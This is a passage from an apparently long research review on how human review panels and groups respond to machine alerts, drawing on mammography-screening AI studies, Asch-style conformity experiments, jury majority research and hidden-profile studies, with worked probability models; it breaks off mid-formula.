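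In Aberdeen, arbitrators usually dismissed a flag because they saw no notable change from the woman's earlier mammograms (53.6% of cases) or because the marked area looked benign (30.2%). They spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the flags, and recalled fewer than 1% of those women. But the software sometimes changed a panel's mind. Four of the 11 extra cancers were in women whose cases had already been through arbitration without a recall.

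In the largest of these studies, the software's warning went to one radiologist before it went to a panel. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed about 460,000 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists could choose to read a mammogram with software that gave no warning about suspicious areas until they had reached a verdict. If a radiologist called an image normal and the software rated it highly suspicious, a warning appeared, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it.

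Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw, or 48%. Panels then recalled 541 of the women whose warnings had been accepted, and 204 of them had cancer. So at least 9% of the warnings were about a woman with cancer, compared with 1% of the software-only flags in Stockholm. The German software rated only 1.5% of mammograms highly suspicious, whereas the Stockholm software flagged 5.7%. The higher acceptance rate may therefore reflect better alerts rather than more trusting radiologists. It also mainly reflects individual decisions, because the panel considered a warning only after a radiologist had accepted it. Eisemann and colleagues do not report how many of the women behind the 1,156 rejected warnings had cancer.

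### When pairs moved towards the machine

A smaller Swedish experiment produced the opposite result. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) gave three radiologists 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Two radiologists read each image, and a pair discussed any that either had flagged. Six weeks later the radiologists repeated the exercise with scores and marks from the Lunit software used in the Stockholm trial visible while they read.

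| | Without software | With software | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers recalled (of 379) | 307 | 284 | 261 |
| Healthy women recalled (of 379) | 124 | 53 | 15 |

Pairs using the software moved halfway towards its detection rate and about two-thirds of the way towards its false-alarm rate. They caught 16 cancers they had missed before, but no longer caught 39 others. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many needless recalls must be avoided to justify one missed cancer. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, the reduction in false alarms would count for much more than in this sample.

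The move towards the machine happened almost entirely before the pairs met. Without the software, individual readers flagged 318 cancers, and discussion reduced the number to 307. With it, they flagged 295, and discussion reduced the number to 284, the same drop of 11. Discussion also removed two false alarms without the software and four with it. The experiment is therefore evidence that the machine influenced individual radiologists, but hardly evidence of drift during discussion.

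The study also had no control group, so some of the change could have come from seeing the images a second time. Its radiologists had no earlier mammograms to compare and knew that no patient would be affected. Because they had seen so many cancers, they had also flagged far more images than radiologists do in ordinary screening, which left plenty of room to move towards a machine that flagged fewer.

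### Testing the explanations

The Swedish experiment and the Stockholm trial differ in when people saw the machine's verdict. Radiologists in the experiment saw the software's marks while reading and moved towards its verdict, while panels in the trial met after two blind readings and mostly dismissed it. This fits Larson and colleagues' proposal that groups with a settled view discount advice. But the radiologists in the German nationwide study had also committed to "normal", and they still accepted half the warnings. Order also cannot explain the gap within the Stockholm trial, because panels there learned of the software's flags and their colleagues' flags at the same stage.

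Perhaps people resist a machine when it flags a problem but readily accept its reassurance. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' experiment, the two readers switched from abnormal to normal 168 times after seeing the software's output, and from normal to abnormal only six times. Part of this imbalance was inevitable, since the software flagged far fewer images than the readers did. In 161 of the 168 switches to normal, the reader had first placed the image in the middle of a five-point scale of suspicion, so reassurance seems to have worked mainly when readers were already unsure.

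Elsewhere, a reassuring result from the software had little effect. When two Stockholm radiologists flagged an image that the software had passed, panels recalled the woman more often than not. The German nationwide study is a more direct test, because its software labelled some images "normal" but showed the label only to radiologists who were using it. Of the images with this label, 5.2% went to a panel when at least one reader used the software and 5.1% when neither did, so the label evidently didn't deter radiologists from asking for a discussion. They found fewer cancers among those images when the software was in use (20 in 154,891 against 25 in 107,164), but they chose when to use it, which may account for the difference.

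The harm done by needless recalls gives panels a reason to dismiss flags of every kind. A needless recall brings more tests and worry within weeks, while a missed cancer may not be found for years and may never be traced to the panel's decision. But a needless recall does the same harm whoever raised the flag, so this harm can't explain why panels discounted the software's flags more heavily. It may help to explain why the Swedish experiment had a different result, since its recalls had no consequences for anyone.

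Professional identity might explain the difference in treatment, if radiologists trust each other more than software. The Stockholm figures fit this explanation, because panels gave less weight to the software than to radiologists both when it raised a flag and when it did not. But the radiologists may also have had more information. A radiologist can consider a lump the woman has reported or her earlier mammograms, while the software judged only the current images. Some recalls that look like loyalty to a colleague may therefore have had a medical reason that the software could not detect.

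Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested whether knowing the source of a mark changes how radiologists judge it. Four radiologists reviewed a first reader's marks, and for a random half of the cases they were not told whether the marks came from a person or from software. They dismissed 13 correct flags from the software, seven when they knew the source and six when they did not. That split gives no sign of a prejudice against machines, though 13 cases are too few to rule one out. Knowing the source made the radiologists more likely to correct the first reader's mistakes (19.1% against 13.6%). *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, a 2025 case study of prostate MRI, also describes persistent under-reliance, so the pattern is not limited to mammography.

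Dembrower and colleagues' explanation is that the panels knew two radiologists had already looked at the image and found nothing, which nudged them towards a negative decision. When a single radiologist raised the flag, only one other had disagreed. On this account, the panels were following the human majority and had no particular objection to the software. That is consistent with the argument for drift, because here the humans' opinion came first. But deference to a human majority doesn't explain why the German panels, which normally include the two original readers, recalled almost four times as large a share of the software's flags as the Stockholm panels did. Researchers could test the explanation directly by hiding the earlier readings from half of the panels and checking whether those panels recalled more women on the software's flag alone.

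## Conformity to colleagues and conformity to a machine

The second premise of the argument for drift is that disagreeing is difficult. A panel member who doubts an alert may have to contradict both the machine and the colleagues who have accepted the alert. Experiments since the 1950s show that many people find it hard to contradict a group, even one that is plainly wrong. The evidence that people are similarly reluctant to contradict a machine is newer and weaker.

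People can go along with others for two reasons. One is informational influence, where they change their minds because they take others' judgements as evidence. The other is normative influence, where they go along to avoid the discomfort or consequences of disagreeing. A nurse who hears two doctors call an alert real may conclude that they noticed something she missed, or she may still think the alert is false but agree to avoid an argument. She votes the same way in both cases, but in the second she doesn't tell the panel about her doubt.

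Private answers help separate normative influence from informational influence. People who conform only to avoid disapproval have no reason to do so when nobody will learn their answer, but people who treat the others' answers as evidence will still follow them. The drop in conformity when answers become private therefore measures normative influence, and the conformity that remains is informational.

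### Asch's lines

Most of this research builds on a procedure designed by the psychologist Solomon Asch. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes groups of seven to nine male students who matched a line to one of three others over 18 rounds. All but one of the students were Asch's accomplices. In 12 of the rounds, the accomplices all chose the same line, which was wrong by at least three-quarters of an inch. The real participant sat near the end of the row and had to answer aloud after hearing most of the others.

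People judging such lines alone are wrong less than 1% of the time. Asch's 123 participants gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never gave it, while some gave it almost every time.

Asch also varied the number of accomplices who opposed the participant:

| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' wrong answers | 3.6% | 13.6% | 31.8% | 35.1% | 37.1% | 31.2% |

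Most of the increase comes between one opponent and three, which is the range that matters in a small panel.

A single ally who answered correctly cut participants' errors to a quarter of their usual level. Errors also fell, to 9%, when one accomplice broke with the majority by choosing a line that was even further off. But if the ally joined the majority after six rounds, participants then gave in about as often as people who had never had an ally.

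Participants' explanations suggest that both kinds of influence affected them. Some quickly decided, "I am wrong, they are right." Others gave in to avoid spoiling the results, or because they thought their disagreement revealed a defect in themselves that they had to hide. Everyone who gave in underestimated how often they had done so, so a panel member's account of why they agreed may not be reliable.

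The finding has held up, at a somewhat lower level. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) pooled 133 experiments that used Asch's line task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, participants conformed on 29% of the rounds in which the majority was wrong, and on 25% in the closest replications. Conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s and was higher in countries whose cultures emphasize the group over the individual. Larger majorities produced more conformity, but the pooled results could not show whether the effect levels off at three opponents, as Asch believed, or keeps growing. More recently, Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in *The power of social influence* and found an error rate of 33%.

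### What happens when answers are private

Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard introduced the distinction between normative and informational influence in their 1955 paper *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, and tested it with Asch's lines. Each of 101 New York students faced a majority of three. Some sat with the accomplices and answered aloud. Others sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, and lights showed them what the other three had supposedly chosen. The majority was wrong on 24 rounds.

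| Average number of errors in 24 rounds | Face to face | Behind partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing down first | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| First wrote their answer on an unsigned sheet that they later threw away | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| First wrote it on a signed sheet that they later handed in | 2.52 | 1.38 |

The partitions reduced errors by only about a sixth, and the students behind them still made far more errors than people do alone. Taken at face value, this means the remaining conformity was informational. But many of the students did not realise that the others couldn't tell who had pressed which button, so the drop in errors probably understates normative influence.

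Later evidence on privacy is mixed. Asch's participants tended to resist the group when they could write their answers privately, according to a summary in *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018). Bond and Smith expected the same pattern across the American experiments but found no significant difference in conformity between those where the majority learned the participant's answer and those where it did not. Only 14 of their 133 experiments kept the answer from the majority, so Bond and Smith could easily have missed a moderate effect.

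Writing an answer down first made much more difference than the partitions did. Deutsch and Gerard also tried a children's writing pad that the students wiped clean after each round. With the pad, errors behind the partitions fell to 3.90, a smaller drop than with paper. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that the students with paper thought someone might see their written answers, and so felt some pressure to stand by them. If so, normative influence can protect a person's first judgement as well as undermine it.

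A shared goal, by contrast, increased errors. Deutsch and Gerard told 15 other students behind partitions that they belonged to one of 20 groups, and that members of the five most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. These students made 12.47 errors on average, about twice as many as those with no group to help, even though every error counted against their own group. Seven of the 15 said they felt obliged to the others. The samples were small, but the result counts against the expectation that shared responsibility will make panel members speak up.

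Uncertainty increased errors. Students made more of them when the experimenter removed the lines before they answered. Those who started with this harder version also made more errors across the whole experiment (5.71 against 4.12), perhaps because giving in once made it easier to do so again.

### Can a machine exert either influence?

Deutsch and Gerard thought that a machine could inform people but hardly pressure them. They wrote that a person may well change their mind if a trusted measuring instrument contradicts what they see, but that this is not normative influence "except in the most indirect sense".

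Experiments with robots mostly support them. Vollmer and colleagues gave 60 adults Asch's task, either alone, with three human accomplices or with three small humanoid robots. The human majority made participants less accurate, but the robots had no detectable effect. With only 20 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Children aged seven to nine did follow the robots, and in the rounds where the robots answered wrongly, 74% of the children's errors matched the robots' answer.

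Adults also follow robots when the right answer is unclear. Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, had 30 people play a game with three robots in which they chose the picture that best matched a word. In six rounds, the robots all chose a different picture from the participant. People who saw the robots' choices switched to them 29% of the time, compared with 6% for people who did not see them. Many stopped switching after the robots were wrong, which suggests that they had treated the robots' choices as evidence.

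Two later experiments also point to normative influence. Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, in *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, used a similar game with 63 people and concluded that robots cause both kinds of conformity. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Adults still can't resist*, objected that people are more likely to meet a robot in a mostly human group than to face a group of only robots. They found that a robot in a mostly human group can exert normative influence on adults. Such a group is closer to a review panel, although an alert on a screen has much less social presence than a robot at the table.

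The most direct evidence of normative pressure from software comes from *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025). In four studies, 1,445 online workers classified simple images that they could classify perfectly without help, yet many followed plainly wrong recommendations from an AI. Discomfort at disagreeing with the AI statistically explained part of this effect. An earlier account of the research, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023), covers three studies with 1,085 workers. They followed the AI's wrong recommendations on between 8.8% and 26.5% of tasks, more often than they followed identical recommendations from humans.

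This seems to conflict with the robot experiments, in which adults ignored a machine that was obviously wrong. The setting may explain the difference. Online workers receive the recommendation as part of a paid job, and Liel and Zalmanson attribute the pressure to the legitimacy that algorithms gain from being part of that job. But discomfort doesn't reliably indicate normative influence, since people may also feel uneasy contradicting an AI they suspect is right. A privacy test like Deutsch and Gerard's would give clearer evidence. If workers followed the AI less when they knew their employer would never see their answers, the pressure would be coming from the employer rather than the software.

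Vollmer and colleagues point out that robots usually belong to somebody and may act as proxies for their owners. Similarly, a reviewer may worry that rejecting an alert contradicts the hospital that bought the system. A specialist could also feel pressure to reject alerts, for fear that deferring to software will look incompetent.

### Panels of AI advisers

If people treat a machine's answer as evidence, several machines that agree should persuade them more than a single machine would. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this on 260 people in Japan. Participants made 50 predictions about either strangers' income, whether strangers would reoffend, or whether strangers would want a second date. They recorded their own answer, saw advice from one, three or five AI models, each right 70% of the time, and then gave a final answer.

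How much people relied on advisers depended on whether the advisers agreed. Adding more advisers did not consistently increase reliance. The table shows how often people with five advisers switched to the majority's answer after first disagreeing with it.

| Task | All five agreed | One dissented | Two dissented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

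A single dissenting adviser significantly reduced switching on the reoffending and dating tasks, though not on the income task. The pattern resembles the effect of an ally in Asch's experiments, but social pressure isn't needed to explain it. Advisers who all agree are more likely to be right than advisers who are split, so a person who cared only about accuracy would also follow unanimous advisers more.

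However, that person would not follow them blindly, and the results for three advisers suggest that unanimity made people worse at telling correct advice from wrong. On the reoffending task, people who first disagreed with correct advice accepted it 31% of the time when the advisers were split and 54% when they were unanimous. For wrong advice, the figures were 25% and 58%. Unanimity raised acceptance of wrong advice by 33 points and of correct advice by 23. The gap was almost the same on the dating task, but on the income task the increase was slightly larger for correct advice. These figures are rough because each participant saw few cases in which unanimous advisers contradicted a correct first answer.

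Participants reported little pressure, averaging 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Those who reported more pressure switched more often in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size, which could easily be chance. Some did describe pressure in their comments, and one felt obliged to go along once the advisers had formed a majority. In a second study, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the advisers faces, names and a conversational style, but people followed them no more than before.

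These experiments support a narrower version of the premise. Machines clearly influence people by informing them, but there is little evidence outside Liel and Zalmanson's work that people feel social pressure not to contradict a machine. In a panel, most of that pressure probably comes from colleagues who have already agreed with the machine.

### Three reviewers and one alert

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla review an alert. Ana speaks first and says it is real. Ben agrees. Carla speaks last and thinks it is false. It is not obvious whether she faces a majority of one, two or three.

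Normative influence depends on whom she would have to contradict. She faces two opponents, or three if the machine exerts as much pressure as a person. At Asch's rates, she would give in 13.6% of the time against two and 31.8% against three. Ben had heard only Ana and the machine, so he faced one opponent or two, with rates of 3.6% and 13.6%. These rates come from students judging lines and cannot predict what reviewers will do. But they suggest that treating the machine as a colleague would matter most in a small panel, because one extra opponent adds little to a majority of seven.

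Informational influence depends on how many separate judgements she has heard. In the report's opening example, 90 of 585 alerts were real, so an alert has about a 15% chance of being real, or odds of 90 to 495. Suppose a reviewer who studies the file without regard to the alert calls 80% of the real cases real, but also 30% of the false ones. Each such verdict of "real" multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7. A reviewer who repeats the machine's verdict would have said "real" whether or not the alert was real, so that verdict leaves the odds unchanged.

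Carla's own verdict of "false" is also evidence. If she is as accurate as the others, it multiplies the odds by 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29.

| How Ana and Ben reached their verdicts | Separate judgements, including the machine's | Chance the alert is real, before Carla's own view | After Carla's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copied | 1 | 15% | 5% |
| Ana copied, Ben judged the file | 2 | 33% | 12% |
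| Both judged the file | 3 | 56% | 27% |

Carla hears the same two sentences in all three cases, but the alert is more than five times as likely to be real in the last case as in the first. The calculation assumes that reviewers who study the file make unrelated mistakes. Since they read the same file, their agreement is usually weaker evidence than calculated here.

A reviewer may also copy the machine only some of the time. If Ana repeats its verdict half the time and otherwise judges the file herself, she will call 90% of real cases real, and 65% of false ones real too. Her agreement then multiplies the odds that the alert is real by only about 1.4. That raises the chance from 15% to 20%, rather than to the 33% it would reach if she always judged the file herself.

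If Ana only copied the machine, Carla has less reason to believe her but still has to contradict her. Many of Asch's participants suspected that the majority were "sheep" following the first person to answer, and they went along anyway. Carla may likewise find it hard to speak up, even if she is right that her colleagues' agreement proves little.

Ben can make a large difference by disagreeing with Ana. Carla then has an ally, and only one colleague is on the machine's side.

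### Would experts give in?

Asch's participants gave the correct answer in nearly two-thirds of the rounds in which the majority was wrong, and Asch warned against drawing too pessimistic a conclusion. They were also students judging lines with nothing at stake, whereas a doctor or a police analyst has training, responsibility for the outcome and a professional duty to object.

A sense of duty seems to help people resist conformity. Some of Asch's independent participants came to believe that the majority was right but kept dissenting because they felt obliged to report what they saw. Liel and Zalmanson found that workers followed the AI less when they thought their decisions had a large effect on real life. Franzen and Mader found that paying people for correct answers reduced errors from 33% to 25%. The payments were small, and both researchers told PsyPost that larger ones might reduce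 conformity further (*Skeptical scientists revisit Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments*, 2023).

But higher stakes may increase conformity when the task is hard. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which 90 people identified suspects alongside two of the experimenters' accomplices, who gave wrong answers. Offering money for accuracy cut conformity by about half when the task was easy and increased it when the task was difficult. Other studies of incentives conflict, and this one was small, but the result makes sense if people look to others when they badly want to be right and cannot tell for themselves. Reviewing an alert is usually more like the difficult task.

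Hardly any of the classic research involved experts. Bond and Smith found no difference between students and other participants, but only 15 of their 133 experiments used non-students, who are not necessarily specialists working in their own field. It also made little difference whether the majority were strangers or acquaintances.

The best evidence about professionals still comes from the breast-screening research. The Stockholm panels evidently had little trouble contradicting the software, but when only the software had flagged a case, they could reject the flag without contradicting a colleague.

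## How an early majority becomes the group's verdict

The third premise of the argument for drift is that an early majority's view becomes the group's verdict, so a machine can settle a case by swaying the first one or two people to give an opinion.

The psychologist James Davis introduced the social decision scheme as a way to study this in *Group decision and social interaction* (1973). A scheme is a rule that gives the probability of each group verdict for each way the members might be split at the start. Researchers can work out a scheme from the starting splits and final verdicts of many groups, or assume one and check how well it predicts the verdicts. The table shows three possible schemes for a panel of three, with each figure giving the chance that the panel accepts the machine's answer.

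| Members who accept it at the start | The majority wins | A random member decides | One objector is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a panel adopted the answer of a randomly chosen member, it would accept the machine's answer as often as its members would alone. A majority therefore changes the overall acceptance rate only if it wins more often than its share of the panel. In a panel of three, two members who agree must prevail more than two-thirds of the time to change the rate.

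### First ballots in real juries

The best-known evidence comes from *The American Jury* (1966), by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel. They interviewed jurors from 225 trials and reconstructed the first vote in each jury room. The side with a majority on that ballot won more than 90% of the time. They concluded that deliberation matters little, because it "brings out the picture, but the outcome is pre-determined". In *Jury Decision Making* (2001), Devine, Clayton and colleagues reviewed 206 studies and also put the figure at about 90%, for both real and mock juries.

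A later survey covered 382 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. *A Jury of One*, by Waters and Hans, reports that strong majorities, such as 8 to 4, prevailed in 89% of juries when they favoured conviction and in 87% when they favoured acquittal. *The Hung Jury*, by Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, counted 11 outright reversals to acquittal among 89 juries that had leaned strongly towards conviction, and three to conviction among 71 that had leaned strongly towards acquittal.

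These averages include many lopsided votes, such as 11 to 1, which say little about a panel split 2 to 1. The closest match is a six-person jury split 4 to 2. Devine and colleagues pooled the results for juries of this size, nearly all of them mock juries:

| Guilty–not guilty at the start | Convicted | Acquitted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–1 | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| 4–2 | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| 3–3 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
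| 2–4 | 3% | 79% | 17% |
| 1–5 | 1% | 92% | 7% |

Mock juries fail to agree far more often than real ones, so a fairer comparison uses only those that reached a verdict. Among these, a 4–2 majority for acquittal won 96% of the time. A 4–2 majority for conviction won 70% of the time, barely more than the 67% expected if the verdict followed a randomly chosen member's view. The influence of a two-to-one majority therefore varies widely between settings, partly because of the burden of proof.

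Juries also often discuss the case before their first ballot. In the four-court survey, only about two jurors in ten said that their jury voted at the very start, and four in ten said that the first vote came in the middle of deliberations or later. By then the jurors had already influenced one another. Nearly a quarter of jurors said they had changed their minds during deliberations, which is hard to reconcile with Kalven and Zeisel's claim that the outcome is fixed beforehand.

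A majority may win because of the evidence rather than its size. Strong evidence of guilt will persuade most jurors before the first ballot and most of the others after it. In a 1984 experiment that Devine and colleagues describe, Garold Stasser and colleagues separated the effect of a majority's size from the effect of its arguments. They set up mock juries with two-thirds majorities and, in some of them, had two members of the majority argue for the other side. Jurors changed their minds according to how many arguments they heard for each verdict, not how many people had started on each side. This suggests that majorities usually win because they have more people to think of arguments.

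Social pressure may become the stronger influence as deliberation goes on. In a study of mock juries that considered three charges in turn, Sarah Tanford and Steven Penrod found that knowing what jurors said improved predictions of the first verdict more than predictions of the later two. Devine and colleagues infer that faction size mattered more for the later verdicts.

The order of voting matters too. Davis and colleagues asked six-person mock juries, each evenly split, to vote one at a time. After three jurors in a row voted guilty, the next juror, who favoured acquittal, was five times as likely to switch as a similar juror in a simultaneous vote. This happened when jurors voted before any discussion, but not when they voted after discussing the case for five minutes. An alert that everyone has seen before the meeting may have a similar effect if members treat it as the first vote.

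Some jurors who vote with the majority still disagree with it. Waters and Hans compared verdicts with what jurors said they would have decided as a "one-person jury". By their most cautious measure, 38% of juries included at least one person who would have decided differently. Some jurors may have thought the question was about their opinion before deliberation, so the figure could include people whom the discussion convinced.

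### How a majority enlarges a lean

Suppose each of three members has a probability *p* of accepting the machine's answer at the start, and the majority always wins. All three accept with probability *p*³. Exactly two accept with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), because any of the three could be the one who objects. The panel's chance of accepting is the sum:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If each member of a three-person panel independently has a 0.60 chance of accepting, the chance that a majority accepts is about 0.65. With five members, it is about 0.68. Majority voting produces this increase even if no member persuades another.

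Subtracting *p* from the formula gives the panel's drift, *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below. If each member would confirm 20% of false alerts, a majority of three will confirm about 10%. Majority rule strengthens whichever way most members already lean, whether towards the machine or against it.

This may help explain why Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, found no general pattern when they reviewed experiments on whether groups are more biased than individuals. It also fits *Propagation of individual bias through group judgment*, which reports two experiments on how people combine uncertain evidence. A vote cannot correct a mistake that most members make, and majority rule failed to reduce individuals' bias on the most difficult problems, though it pooled their information well on some others.

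Majority rule amplifies the leading view only slightly when opinion is nearly balanced. In the COMPAS experiment, it would have raised acceptance of wrong predictions from 53% to only 54.5%, but Chiang and colleagues observed 68% in groups.

That calculation assumes every case is equally tempting. Allowing cases to differ explains a little more of the gap, because a majority adds more when members lean heavily one way. But even the most favourable mix of cases with an average of 0.53 would bring a majority of three to only about 0.60. Unless chance inflated the measured gap, something other than majority rule must have produced much of it.

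### Giving ties to the machine

Majority rule also can't decide a split pair, and 43 of the 92 groups in the COMPAS experiment were pairs. If split pairs always go with the machine, a pair rejects the machine's answer only when both members do, so the chance of accepting it is 1 − (1 − *p*)². For wrong predictions this is 1 − 0.47², or 0.78. Averaging over the 49 groups of three and the 43 pairs gives about 0.65, close to the observed 0.68.

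The same model can be checked against the correct predictions, of which individuals accepted 63%.

| | Alone | Threes, majority wins | Pairs, ties go to the machine | All groups, model | All groups, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions accepted | 53% | 54.5% | 78% | 65% | 68% |
| Correct predictions accepted | 63% | 69% | 86% | 77% | 76% |

If split pairs tossed a coin instead of deferring to COMPAS, the model would predict 54% and 66%, which fits much less well. The tie-break model also explains why groups' extra agreement with COMPAS was no more common when COMPAS was right, since a pair that defers because it cannot agree has learned nothing about which answer is correct.

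This model is only an illustration. Chiang and colleagues neither proposed nor tested it. It assumes that members form their first opinions independently, that all cases are equally hard and that pairs never settle a disagreement by argument. Some pairs started as groups of three and may have judged their first few cases that way.

The chat logs offer only anecdotal support. Chiang and colleagues quote three messages as examples of the machine breaking a tie, and two of them came from the same person. One result counts against the model. Groups whose members leaned in opposite directions agreed with COMPAS less often than other groups did. Many of these groups were probably pairs, which should have agreed with COMPAS more often if split pairs deferred to it. That result is weak, but comparing pairs with groups of three would be a good test, because the model predicts that pairs accepted far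 more of COMPAS's wrong predictions than groups of three did.

Deferring to the machine in a tie can be sensible. *Beyond AI advice* examines a procedure in which a second person decides whenever the first person and an AI disagree. The AI's answer therefore stands unless both people reject it, as in the tie-break model. The second person rejected wrong AI answers in only 47% of these cases, while people who received the AI's answer as advice rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. The procedure still produced more accurate decisions overall, because the AI was right 77% of the time across the ten datasets. The same rule would work badly for a panel that sees only alerts, 85% of which are false.

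### When one correct member is enough

On some problems the size of the majority hardly matters, because anyone who finds the answer can prove it to the rest. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin called such answers demonstrable. *Information-sharing and aggregation models for interacting minds* (2011) describes a decision scheme for these problems, "truth wins", in which a group is right if at least one member is. The paper limits the scheme to such problems and suggests it is unlikely to fit judgements about what people have seen.

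Under the scheme, a panel of three whose members each accept 53% of wrong answers would accept a wrong answer only if all three did, which would happen about 15% of the time (0.53³), compared with 54.5% under majority rule. The panel would also accept about 95% of correct answers, because a single supporter could prove the case.

Real groups come close to this on some tasks. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately to discover a hidden rule about playing cards, such as "even Diamonds and odd Hearts" (an example from the course notes *Group deliberation*). Groups did as well as the second-best of the four individuals at finding the correct rule, and as well as the best individual at rejecting rules that the cards had already disproved.

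This difference makes sense because a single card can refute a proposed rule, while any number of cards that fit the rule may also fit another one. The difference is encouraging for a panel member who doubts an alert, because their task is to refute it.

Whether a doubter can refute an alert depends on what the alert is about. If a camera system matches a face to a suspect who was in prison at the time, one officer with the prison record can end the discussion. A reviewer at an AI company can do the same by showing that a flagged threat is a line from a published novel.

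Other facts undermine the reason for an alert without showing that the alert is false. If a sepsis score relied on another patient's blood result, a nurse can prove the mix-up, but the patient may still have sepsis. The same problem arose in the British breast-screening study when the software marked the wrong place in a woman who did have cancer.

Alerts that predict the future are the hardest to refute, because no one in a meeting can prove that a patient will stay stable for the next 12 hours. Members can only offer and weigh reasons, so the number of people on each side is likely to matter more. A panel can sometimes replace the prediction with a question it can answer, for example by repeating a blood test before deciding.

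## Why shared information outweighs what one member knows

If only one panel member knows a fact that undermines an alert, it can affect the group's decision only if that member mentions it and the others take it seriously. The fourth premise of the argument for drift is that both steps often fail. Groups spend more time on shared information, meaning facts every member had before the discussion, than on facts only one member had.

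### A hidden profile on a hospital ward

Suppose a nurse, a doctor and a pharmacist review a sepsis alert on a ward where two alerts in three are real. They all know the score is above the threshold because the patient has a fast heartbeat, fast breathing and a high white-cell count. Each also knows something the others don't.

| Member | What only this member knows | Chance the alert is real, given what this member knows |
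|---|---|---|
| Nurse | The patient had just walked down the corridor when the heart rate was taken | 55% |
| Doctor | The patient has breathed fast for years because of lung disease | 55% |
| Pharmacist | The patient takes a steroid that raises the white-cell count | 55% |
| Someone who knew all three facts | | 30% |

The percentages hold if each private fact is 60% as common among patients with sepsis as among patients with false alerts, and the facts are independent. The odds that the alert is real start at 2 to 1. One fact lowers them to 1.2 to 1, a 55% chance, and all three lower them to 0.43 to 1, a 30% chance. If the panel confirms any alert that is more likely real than false, each member would vote to confirm this one, but they would reject it if they pooled what they knew. The same conflict arises for any threshold between 30% and 55%.

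Psychologists call such a task a hidden profile, because the right answer appears only when members pool facts that each holds alone. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example with the same structure. Three people all know the same two incriminating facts about a suspect, and each also knows a different exonerating fact. All three would vote guilty, although together they know three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones.

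Private facts cause this problem only when they support a different conclusion from the shared ones. If the nurse, doctor and pharmacist each had a private reason to think the alert was real, the panel would reach the right answer even if nobody mentioned any of them. Experimenters build hidden profiles on purpose, so their results can't show how often real panels face one.

### What groups do with a hidden profile

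*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the first such experiment. Students in groups of four chose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In 18 groups, every member read everything. In the other 38, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and each read a different two, so the group together had all eight. Everyone in these groups also read all of B's good points and at most half of B's bad ones.

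The table combines the two versions of the experiment in which the facts were split.

| | Everyone read everything | Facts split among members |
|---|---|---|
| Members who preferred A before discussion | 67% | 23% |
| Members who preferred A after discussion | 85% | 19% |
| Groups that chose A | 83% | 18% |

Groups with split facts could have worked out that A was the best candidate, and the experimenters had warned members that their colleagues might know things they didn't. But discussion moved the groups slightly further from A. Afterwards, members remembered more of the winning candidate's good points, which most of them had known from the start, but no more of the bad points that their colleagues could have told them.

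Only seven of the 38 groups chose A, and all seven happened to include at least two members who had favoured A before the discussion. In one version, Stasser and Titus split the early support between B and C, hoping the disagreement would make members share more information. It didn't, although *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006) found that initial disagreement can help.

*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 studies and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the facts. If this figure compares odds, as meta-analyses usually do, and 80% of fully informed groups chose correctly, then about 33% of groups with a hidden profile would do so.

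Facts that only one member knows can help when they come up. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups discussed shared facts more than unshared ones, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

### How often a fact comes up

Part of the explanation is chance. As Stasser and Titus point out, the more people know a fact, the more likely it is that at least one of them will remember it and mention it. Suppose each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability *p*, independently of the others. The fact stays out of the discussion only if all *n* of them fail to mention it, so it comes up with probability

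1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

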